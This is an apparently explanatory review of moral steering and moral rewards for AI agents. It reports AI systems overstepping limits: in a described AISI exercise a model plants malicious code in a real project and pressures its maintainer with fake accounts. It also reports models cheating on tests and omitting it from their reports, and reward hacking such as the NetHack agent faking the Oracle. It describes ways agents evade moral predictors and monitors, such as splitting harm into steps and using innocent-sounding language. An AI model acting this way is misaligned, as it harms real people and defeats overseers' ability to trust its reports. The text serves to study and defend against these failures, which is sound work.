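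The most likely explanation is that any interference disrupts the agent's plans, including the harmful ones. If the classifier makes a fifth of the moves, the agent has an 11% chance of making ten moves in a row itself, and one odd choice can close off a branch of the story. Mixing the agent's choices with random ones would test this. The direction of steering matters more at higher values of α. At α = 0.8, violations were 96 when the classifiers pushed away from harm and 110 when they pushed towards it.

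Scores also varied widely across the ten games. The reward-trained agent's score for killing had a standard deviation of 190, larger than its mean of 162, so a few games must account for much of the total. The improvements in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

Better classifiers would not have prevented the loss of points. The existing ones produce many false positives for rare wrongs, but even the oracle, which produces none, earned only 13.1 points because it also does not account for the game's rewards.

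Mujtaba and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 2 7B, with a prompt asking it to behave morally. It earned 12.39 points with 97 violations, about the same as steering at α = 1. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023 and played barely better than chance, so this result is weak evidence of what current models would do with the same instruction.

### Less killing, more lying

At α = 1, the wrong that an agent was steered against averaged 68, but its total violations averaged 95. Part of the gap is because the other nine wrongs were not targets. But Mujtaba and colleagues also found that when killing, physical harm and power-seeking went down, deception and spying tended to go up. They suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a violent one, such as lying to get past someone instead of killing them.

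The same thing happens at the castle gate. The stealing classifier does not flag lying, so the adventurer lies 38% of the time with α = 0.5, up from 26%. In the scene with the wounded man, an agent steered away from killing would rob him.

Other wrongs, including killing, stealing and non-physical harm, fell together. Killing and physical harm were especially closely linked, partly because every killing also counts as physical harm. The correlations compare totals for whole agents, so they don't show that an agent lied in the same scene where it would otherwise have killed.

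Most people would consider replacing a murder with a lie an improvement, but it doesn't change the total number of violations because each one counts equally. A developer could therefore underestimate the benefit of steering against killing by looking at the total, or miss the extra lying by looking only at killing.

The obvious remedy is to steer against several wrongs at once, but the method does this badly because it turns each classifier's scores into a policy and then averages the policies. If the adventurer also has a lying classifier, the averaged policy takes the lantern only half the time, even at α = 1. It steals 25% of the time because the lying classifier doesn't penalise theft, and lies 25% of the time because the theft classifier doesn't penalise lying. With ten classifiers, an act that only one of them penalises would still be about nine-tenths as likely as an innocent one.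 Adding up the classifiers' scores before applying the softmax would fix this, and the adventurer would take the lantern more than 99% of the time.

The experiments with two targets fit this. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered against deception and non-physical harm together at α = 0.5, the scores were 88 and 98, compared with 79 and 89 with a single target.

Steering also has side effects in language models, where there is no list of choices to explain them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, changed the behaviour of three models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They measured 67 behaviours, and steering one of them significantly shifted 22 to 33 others on average. How two behaviours moved together sometimes depended on which one was steered. In one model, steering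 towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A developer therefore can't assume that two behaviours that rise together in one experiment will do so in another.

### Turning moral training around

Mujtaba and colleagues also applied the reversed classifiers to the morally trained agents. The table shows the score for each wrong when that wrong was the target, with the reward-trained agent's score for comparison.

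| Wrong | Morally trained | Reversed, α = 0.2 | Reversed, α = 0.8 | Trained for reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 102 | 102 | 163 | 162 |
| Deception | 98 | 116 | 162 | 142 |
| Intending harm | 114 | 127 | 164 | 172 |
| Stealing | 105 | 110 | 137 | 134 |
| Unfairness | 121 | 109 | 108 | 172 |

At α = 0.8, the effect of moral training on killing, deception and stealing was gone. Total violations rose only from 106 to 111, because each agent had a single target. Points fell from 27.65 to 14.6. The reversed agents were as violent or deceitful as the reward-trained ones but much worse at the games.

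This is weaker evidence that moral training is fragile than it may seem, because at α = 0.8 the classifier determines four-fifths of the moves and the agent's training has little influence on its behaviour. At α = 0.2, killing had not increased.

It does show that moral training gives no protection against someone who controls how the agent's actions are selected. A classifier that recognises killing can be used to steer the agent towards killing instead of away from it by changing one sign. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer might need to undo training that targeted the wrong values. Anyone who obtains the agent and the classifiers can make the same change.

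Steering the morally trained agents in the intended direction did little to reduce violations. At α = 0.2, violations fell from 105.7 to 104.0, and points fell from 27.65 to 18.3.

### When steering is worth using

Much of the loss of points probably comes from averaging, and other ways of combining policies may do better. Hossain and colleagues combined a finished policy with a separate guide, both by averaging and by multiplying, on simulated robots that run and hop. The finished policy alone earned a return of 1,411. When they replaced the guide with a random one, multiplying the policies gave 1,500 and averaging them gave 164.

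Multiplying the policies still worked with a random guide because it gives more weight to whichever policy is more certain, and a random guide is very uncertain about how to move. Their averaging blends the two intended movements, whereas Mujtaba and colleagues chose between the two at random. A moral predictor can be confident and wrong, and multiplying would then offer less protection.

Multiplying doesn't always preserve skill either. For robots trained partly on expert recordings, steering lowered returns in all nine tests, even when the original policy had 90% of the weight. One walking robot's return fell from 4,920 to 78. Outside corrections can easily disrupt a skill that depends on precise sequences of movements, and they may also disrupt an agent following a long plan.

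Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also steer the agent by multiplication, but their guide predicts further ahead. It is a second network, trained on recordings of the finished agent with some random moves mixed in, that estimates how each action will affect fairness by the end of the episode. In a harvesting game with four crops, the original agent got almost all its reward from one crop. Steering raised the total reward from 700 to 804, though one crop still supplied 90% of it. For an agent trained for fairness from the start, that share was about 42%, but the total reward was only 483. In a wildlife simulation, by contrast, the steered agents balanced two species more evenly than agents trained for fairness.

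A moral version of this guide could account for more than the immediate action, as Li and colleagues' constraint does, but it would need recordings in which every moral wrong is labelled.

Steering suits a developer who can't retrain an agent and needs to reduce one particular kind of wrongdoing quickly, even if performance drops considerably. The developer can adjust α at any time and reuse the same classifier with other agents, whereas moral training has to be repeated for each one. If retraining is possible, the MACHIAVELLI results clearly support doing that instead.

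Steering can't teach an agent anything, so a steered agent has only the plans it learned when harm carried no penalty. If a plan depends on a theft and the classifier blocks it, the agent has never learned what to do next. The morally trained agent, by contrast, had 50,000 steps to find routes that earned points with less harm, and it found enough to keep 93% of the reward-trained agent's score. Reweighting the options also can't help in a scene where every option is harmful.

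## What happens when language models are trained on moral rewards?

The agents in the text games had no information about right and wrong, so a separate model had to supply the moral judgements. A language model has already learned a good deal about morality from its training text. Training it with a moral reward therefore needs to teach it less, but must make it act on what it has learned.

### Rewards written by hand

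The simplest way to train a language model on moral rewards is to write the rewards by hand, without a learned predictor. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, which they trained on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. One reward, based on duty-based (deontological) ethics, penalises the model for betraying a player who cooperated in the previous round. Another, based on utilitarianism, adds the other player's payoff to the model's own.

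Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In any single round, a selfish player gains a point by betraying, whatever the other player does. The utilitarian reward adds both players' points together, so the model gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 if one player betrays and 2 if both do. Cooperating therefore always earns it 2 points more. The duty-based reward subtracts 3 from the model's ordinary payoff for betraying a player who cooperated last time, which makes cooperation the better choice only with such a player. The utilitarian model would keep cooperating with someone who betrays it every round, while the duty-based model would retaliate.

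Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* argues that those games were too similar to the training game to show much about generalisation.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports a harder test, in which training on games with numerical payoffs and no moral language reduced a model's harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This worked with public goods games, in which several players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, but not with two-player games of reciprocity. The complexity of the environment also had to match the model's ability. The prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game that most of this research uses, may therefore be a poor choice for training.

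Hand-written rewards, like other explicit rules, cover only what the programmer thought to define. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* therefore proposes combining them with learned reward models.

### Rewarding a chosen moral framework

*MoralReason* used written dilemmas instead of games. Each of its 680 scenarios has two possible actions, and human annotators had disagreed on all of them. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, reasoned through every scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the labels. In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

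A separate training run for each framework started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. For each dilemma, the model wrote four answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward has two parts:

- 3 points for choosing the action that fits the framework, −1 for choosing the other action, and −3 for giving no clear decision;
- 0.3 points for each word in the reasoning that appears on a list of the framework's typical terms, up to 2 points.

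The limit on keyword points keeps vocabulary from outweighing the decision. A model that picks the wrong action but uses plenty of the right words gets −1 + 2 = 1 point, while one that picks the right action and uses none of them gets 3. But the keywords earn the same points whether or not they relate to the decision, so the "reasoning-level" reward doesn't measure whether the argument supports the choice.

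The test used 50 dilemmas that the model had not seen in training, and the prompts didn't mention any framework. The researchers measured how well the model's choices fitted each framework and converted the results into three scores that add up to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 in the model trained for it, and the deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The conversion exaggerates differences between frameworks, so a model can score 0.964 without making the utilitarian choice 96% of the time.

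The deontological score is also the peak from halfway through training, after which the score declined, and the researchers selected that peak using the test dilemmas themselves. The virtue-ethics score started at 0.586 and only fell. The paper attributes this to the model's existing preference for virtue ethics, but that starting score left plenty of room for improvement.

The utilitarian result shows that a reward can teach a small model to apply a standard to new dilemmas from the same collection. Whether that is an improvement depends on the standard, since one of the labels the utilitarian model learned from was to kill the wounded soldier. In both training and testing, the model only had to say which action to take, and never had to carry it out or give up anything for it.

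### Paying for moral reasoning

Singh's prisoner's dilemma experiments used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of the word lists. It scored each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4, based on how well the reasoning followed duty-based ethics, how good it was, whether it supported the chosen move and whether it seemed designed to please the judge. For comparison, Singh also trained models with a moral reward for the moves themselves, in the style of Tennant and colleagues.

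Singh then tested the models on 205 written scenarios with four possible actions each, with and without added prompts meant to push the models towards immoral choices. Each action had a score from 0 to 1 for features such as harm, deception and selfishness, with lower scores being better. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-27B, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure |
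|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Random reward, with pressure during training | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Moral reward for moves, with pressure during training | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Judge's reward for reasoning, with pressure during training | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The random reward had the same range as the judge's scores and also came after every answer. It made almost no difference, so neither practice with pressure nor reinforcement learning in general explains the improvement, which depended on something in the judge's scores.

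It's less clear that the moral content of the rewards made the model more stable. Singh did not test a judge that scored a non-moral quality, such as clarity, and acknowledges that the model may have picked up habits from the judge. Gemma-2-27B also cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before any training, so the reward for moves could teach it little about cooperating. In one run, only 10 of 3,040 answers would have earned a positive moral reward for the move, yet the model became almost as stable as the one trained with the judge. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still push training in a useful direction, but also that some property of sparse rewards may have produced part of the effect, whether or not the rewards were moral.

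The training that produced this gain also lowered the model's accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, from 78.0% to 66.5% with either moral reward. Training on the game payoff alone left accuracy at 77.5%. Singh checked that the model was still giving readable answers, so the drop came from changed judgements. The two smaller models did not lose accuracy, and Gemma-2-9B improved slightly with the judge's reward, from 81.0% to 83.5%.

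The larger model therefore became worse at judging moral questions while making slightly better choices in the scenarios. A developer using one model as both the agent and its moral predictor would have to measure the two abilities separately, because training can improve one and damage the other.

Singh also reports that the judge's scores for a 2-billion-parameter model hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and concludes that the model learned to produce moral language instead of making moral choices. But the model could have learned little from a nearly constant score, which adds about the same amount to the reward for every answer. It may have written equally respectable reasoning for cooperation and betrayal from the start. The origin of these figures is also unclear, because Singh credits them to Tennant and colleagues, whose experiments used hand-written rewards and no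 LLM judge.

If a judge reads only the reasoning, and a model can justify betrayal as well as it can justify cooperation, the game payoff alone determines which the model learns. Singh's judge also checked whether the reasoning supported the move, but a consistent argument for betrayal would pass that check.

### Winning the argument

The self-judging model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* took no actions. Its training was based on the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better. The researchers extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature, each involving a conflict between two duties. A logic program checked that no course of action could satisfy both duties, so the model could not resolve a dilemma by compromise. Each dilemma was paired with five ethical frameworks, and the model had to argue from whichever one it was given.

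For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders. If it preferred a different answer after the order changed, the result counted as a tie. From the wins, losses and ties, the program estimated a strength s for each answer, using this formula for the probability that answer i beats answer j:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν · exp(sⱼ))

The constant ν is greater than 1 and allows for ties. With ν = 1.5, an answer of strength 1 beats an answer of strength 0 in 64% of comparisons, loses in 20% and ties in 16%. The program subtracted a length penalty from each answer's strength. Training then made an answer more likely if its score after the penalty was above the average of the other seven.

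The judge's preferences were reasonable at the start. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated, the judge agreed with the human ratings on 78.5% of the pairs it could decide. Agreement was 93.3% when people strongly preferred one argument and 55.0% when they had little preference.

The table compares the original model with the trained one, and with the original model given four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

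| Measure | Original | Trained | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

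Training made the model more decisive but no less inclined to side with whoever is telling the story (sycophancy). The model got worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with a definite right answer.

The model also came to use words such as "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. The paper compares an early answer, which explains why human dignity has unconditional worth, with a later one that states what "we must" do. The reward favoured this style under all five frameworks, so the model learned to sound certain whichever position it was told to defend.

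Even the gain in consistency did not extend to judging other people's arguments. On that task, the trained model's preferences changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Putting four examples in the prompt improved consistency more than the whole training process did, but it also made the model far more likely to accept the user's framing.

The results are for one small model, trained once in each of three set-ups, and a larger judge might reward something better than style. But the main weakness would remain with larger models, because the reward compared arguments for an assigned position and did not depend on whether that position was right. It therefore gave the model no training signal for when to reject the position.

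### A moral reward next to a harmful one

In practice, a developer would use a moral reward alongside other rewards that pull the model towards misbehaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first taught it a constitution, a written set of rules for its conduct, which included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. Two other rules were to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. The original model had neither preference, so these rules made it easy to see whether training had worked.

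The model learned the constitution from invented documents about it and from example answers that followed it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the model's answers against the constitution and supplied the reward. After this, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for breaking its rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of such requests. After 60 steps, it did so for 82%, compared with 60% for the models that had learned the constitution. After 120 steps, those models were about as harmful as the original model with the same training.

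Mixing the moral reward back in helped only a little. The constitution judge took over scoring for some of the other prompts, while harmful answers to the rewritten requests still received a reward. The rate was 65% after 120 steps.

As a control, Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without the rule against harm, and it learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the model trained with the rule. This suggests that even the delay had little to do with that rule. The delay may come from the extra training in general, or from the other rules.

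The second experiment is closer to ordinary agent training. The model worked on multi-step programming tasks and could earn the reward by cheating. The test tasks had checks that contradicted the instructions, so only a cheating program could pass. On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate of the original gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the rule against gaming an evaluation also learned to cheat.

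Khursheed and colleagues then filled about a quarter of each training step with questions whose answers the constitution judge scored, including some about not gaming a metric. This did not reduce the models' cheating. They could still be rewarded both for following the rule in conversation and for breaking it in their programs.

This is a close test of a moral reward as a regulariser, but it differs from the penalty r − λc, which applies to the harmful act itself. Here, the judge never scored the cheating programs, so the weight λ on cheating was effectively zero. A judge that detected the cheating and penalised it heavily enough might have prevented it.

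The result is still a problem for moral predictors, because every predictor misses some wrongs. When it misses one, the developer has to rely on the agent generalising from the wrongs it was penalised for. In these experiments, what the agent learned from scored conversations did not generalise to unscored programs, where cheating was rewarded.

They did carry over when no reward opposed them. On short writing tasks that revealed how to fool a grader, the models with a constitution cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b, even after both had learned to cheat at programming. The preference for the listed cheeses also mostly survived.

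The experiments tested a single model of moderate size under harsh conditions. Every programming environment allowed cheating, and half of the prompts in the first experiment had the mathematical form. The judge's questions were short exchanges, whereas the programming tasks ran over many steps. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that longer tasks, or more of them, might have worked better.

The moral training also changed how the models explained their misbehaviour. When the models that had learned a constitution gave harmful answers, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so only 34% of the time and often gave no justification. A monitor could look for such arguments, but a judge that rewards moral reasoning might mistakenly reward the more convincing ones.

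### Judging and acting

A much more capable model has shown a similar gap between its judgements and its actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

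During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examined whether this mistake explained the attack. The researchers replayed the situation in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it questions about the situation.

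With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task from the same summary, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 pieces of evidence.

Evidence that let the model recognise the harm when asked had not stopped it from attacking. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

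Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, so it might behave differently elsewhere.

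The models often attacked without considering harm. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep in their projects.

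Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They didn't have the details of that training, so their experiments can't show whether a moral reward contributed to the gap or would have closed it. All their evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, but weaker models behaved similarly in the much simpler repeated games of *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, even though the prompt made the moral context explicit.

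A common argument for using capable language models as moral agents is that they answer moral questions well. Current models agree with the majority of people on nearly 90% of ETHICS scenarios, but a high score on such questions is weak evidence of how the same model will act when a task gives it a reason to act otherwise. Rewarding a model for good answers to moral questions may mainly improve its answers rather than its behaviour.

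The gap is also a reason to keep the moral predictor separate from the agent. If a separate copy of Mythos 5 had been asked about each action before the agent took it, that copy could have vetoed the attack in many of the replays. This would use the model's judgement without relying on the agent to consult it.

But this would probably have failed in the original incident. Without the added evidence, Mythos 5 often said the maintainer was simulated, even when the researchers asked it separately, because it was working from a summary it had written itself. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar problem in one of Anthropic's own incidents, where Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify it. A separate judge therefore needs an account of the facts that does not come from the agent.

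## Why might an agent learn to satisfy the predictor without acting well?

Even a predictor with an independent account of the facts will occasionally approve a harmful act by mistake, and training can teach the agent to repeat that act habitually. Reward hacking often begins this way, and the agent doesn't need to know that the predictor exists.

### How a search turns up rare mistakes

Suppose a predictor wrongly passes 2% of harmful plans. If an agent tests 10 harmful plans against it and the predictor's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 100 plans, it is about 87%.

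A better predictor only delays this. If it wrongly passes 0.2% of harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is back up to 86% after 1,000 such plans. That figure assumes the predictor's mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. Ten rewordings of the same theft give the agent fewer than ten separate chances, but if one gets through, many similar ones probably will too.

Real error rates can be well above 2%. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a chatbot's response is harmful. Jev passed 30 of 267 responses (11.2%) with high confidence, even though people had labelled them all harmful. At that rate, a search over 10 harmful responses would have a 70% chance of finding at least one that passes.

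### When is a measured reward safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, the reward the agent learns from. J₁(π) is the expected total true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) is its expected total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

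J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent that switches from π′ to π then scores better and behaves worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although two clean rooms are better than one. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, this conflict disappears among policies that always clean the same rooms, but it returns if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

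Skalse and colleagues proved that an agent can score higher on almost any proxy reward while doing worse on the true reward. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, this is impossible only if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order.

To illustrate the reasoning with the pharmacy robot, suppose the true reward and the proxy both rank paying best, robbing the pharmacist at knifepoint worst, and shoplifting somewhere in between. The robot could also decide by lottery, paying with probability p and robbing otherwise. Suppose shoplifting is as good as the lottery with p = 0.3 under the true reward, and as good as the lottery with p = 0.7 under the proxy. The lottery with p = 0.5 is then better than shoplifting under the true reward but worse under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this,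 the two rewards would have to give the same p for every policy, and they would then rank all policies identically. This version of the proof assumes that the robot can draw the lottery once and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues needed more mathematics for policies without a memory.

A moral predictor therefore has to predict correctly both which of two acts is worse and how much worse it is. The ETHICS classifier's probabilities do not measure the size of that difference.

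Restricting the agent to a smaller set of policies does not help much. Skalse notes in *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary for the Alignment Forum, that the result also covers the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given one. Safe, non-trivial proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. But Skalse explains that they exist mainly because a tiny change to a reward can leave the ranking of those policies almost unchanged, so they are of little practical use.

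The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not imply that an agent will hack the reward. Some of the disagreements it covers are harmless because the agent would never have found the behaviour that the proxy undervalues. Skalse and colleagues give the example that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, and they describe their definition as arguably too strict.

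### What happens as training continues

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this problem. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

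One way of optimising is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the predictor picks its favourite. For this method, the gain in gold score followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β describes how fast the predictor's errors reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain would peak when choosing among about 150 answers and return to zero at about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

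Larger predictors and more training data gave better results. Predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The same pattern has appeared with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models trained with rubrics, lists of criteria that an answer should meet. On a medical task, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the measured reward kept rising to 72%. On a science task, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

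Sometimes performance hardly improves before it falls. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions was right on 50.0% of a small test set at step 15 and 33.3% at step 45, while its measured reward rose. By the end of training, it had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

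Not every flawed predictor leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor which adds the same constant to every score still ranks all outputs correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training makes more common.

The closest measurement to moral prediction comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained two chatbots using Jev's probability of harm, p. On harmful requests, the reward was 1 − p. Before training, one chatbot complied with 28.7% of the requests in a standard test. Training with a version of the reward that also scored helpfulness reduced this to 3.3% or less. The researchers also used a separate classifier to look for harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. The number of these fell in all 11 runs, although the fall was not always statistically clear. In most runs, however, they made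 up a larger share of the remaining harm, because training reduced the harm Jev missed more slowly than the harm it could detect.

### Ways past the predictor

An agent can satisfy a moral predictor by making a wrong sound innocent. The Jiminy Cricket agents had little scope for this because they chose from short commands, but a language model writes its own messages and reports. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A pharmacy robot trained with such a predictor might learn to apologise while stealing the medicine. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recounts a case in which a changed prompt raised a score for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.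 A model could similarly learn moral language without making moral choices.

An agent can also avoid penalties by splitting the harm into small steps. Suppose the robot puts the box in its bag (scored 0.2 for wrongness), peels off the security tag (0.3) and walks out (0.1). The two extra steps lower the value of stealing from 17 to 15. With a threshold of 0.5 and a fixed penalty of 10, no step is penalised, and the robot steals because paying is worth only 12. With a penalty of 10 times the score, the penalties total 6, stealing is worth 9, and the robot pays. Proportional penalties are harder to avoid by splitting, though they also add up over long sequences of honest actions. A predictor that scored all three steps together might detect the theft under either rule.

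The agent can also change what the predictor sees. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model. Language models can do something similar by leaving facts out of a report. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so only a cheating program could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. They identified the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. A judge that read only the models' reports would have missed much of the cheating.

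Finally, an agent can commit wrongs that the predictor does not score, just as the MACHIAVELLI agents tended to lie more when classifiers steered them away from killing. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar effect in robots that learn from a model's judgements of images. Their success rate on the task rose while one kind of failure became more common, so a developer who checked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

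### Two harmless rewards and a hallucination

Combining two rewards can cause hacking that neither causes alone. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) reports an example in NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The language model Llama 2 chose the more promising message from pairs of game messages, and a reward model learned to predict these choices. The agent maximised a weighted sum of this learned reward and the game's own reward.

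With the learned reward alone, the agent played much as a careful person would. It explored, stayed alive longer and was less likely to kill its own pet. One task gives 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained only on this task reward made no progress. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never went past the first level.

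The agent found a way to hallucinate the Oracle. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mould, after which other monsters appeared to it as random characters. It then stood next to a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle, and the game's program counted the task as complete.

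Klissarov and colleagues named this "misalignment by composition", because each reward leads to good behaviour on its own but the combination does not. The game's reward was already flawed, since the program checked only what the character looked like. An agent trained on that reward alone was too weak to exploit the flaw, but the learned reward gave it the survival skills it needed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, adds that the learned reward may have led the agent to explore further and find rarer features of the game.

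A moral predictor would not necessarily have prevented this. Apart from killing the mould, the agent did nothing that people would call wrong, and a penalty for violence would even have encouraged it to stand peacefully beside the monster. The result also depended on details a developer could easily overlook. When the researchers reworded Llama 2's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. So it is not enough to test a moral predictor and a task reward separately.

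### Does a penalty face less pressure than a goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues against any design in which an agent aims for high ratings from an evaluator. Suppose a developer who wants diamonds builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an agent that searches for plans the grader rates highly. The agent's goal is then a high estimate, and producing diamonds is only one way to get it. If some useless plan would fool the grader into an enormous estimate, the agent has an incentive to look for it, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. To prevent this, the grader would have to be right about every plan the agent could think of.

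Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. It might also misjudge a plan, but it would have a reason to avoid plans that exploit its own errors, because they would not produce diamonds. Critics reply that this moves the problem to the agent's values, which training may get slightly wrong and which a capable agent would pursue just as hard. They also object that the argument works best against a fixed grader, and that a grader might improve along with the agent.

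If a predictor supplies part of the reward, training favours whatever behaviour the predictor rates as acceptable, whether or not the agent is trying to fool it. The argument is about what an agent wants, but the overoptimisation curves do not depend on that. The Jiminy Cricket agents had no concept of a predictor judging them.

A defender of moral predictors can answer Turner by using the predictor to penalise or ban actions rather than making its score the agent's goal. The best possible result is then to avoid being flagged, which most ordinary actions already achieve, so the agent gains nothing by looking for an act that the predictor would rate as extraordinarily good. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, partly supports this. It argues that a system is less likely to exploit a helper model when its goal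 is largely independent of the helper's output, and more likely when the helper supplies its training signal. A moral penalty falls somewhere between these cases, because the penalty depends on the predictor but the task reward does not.

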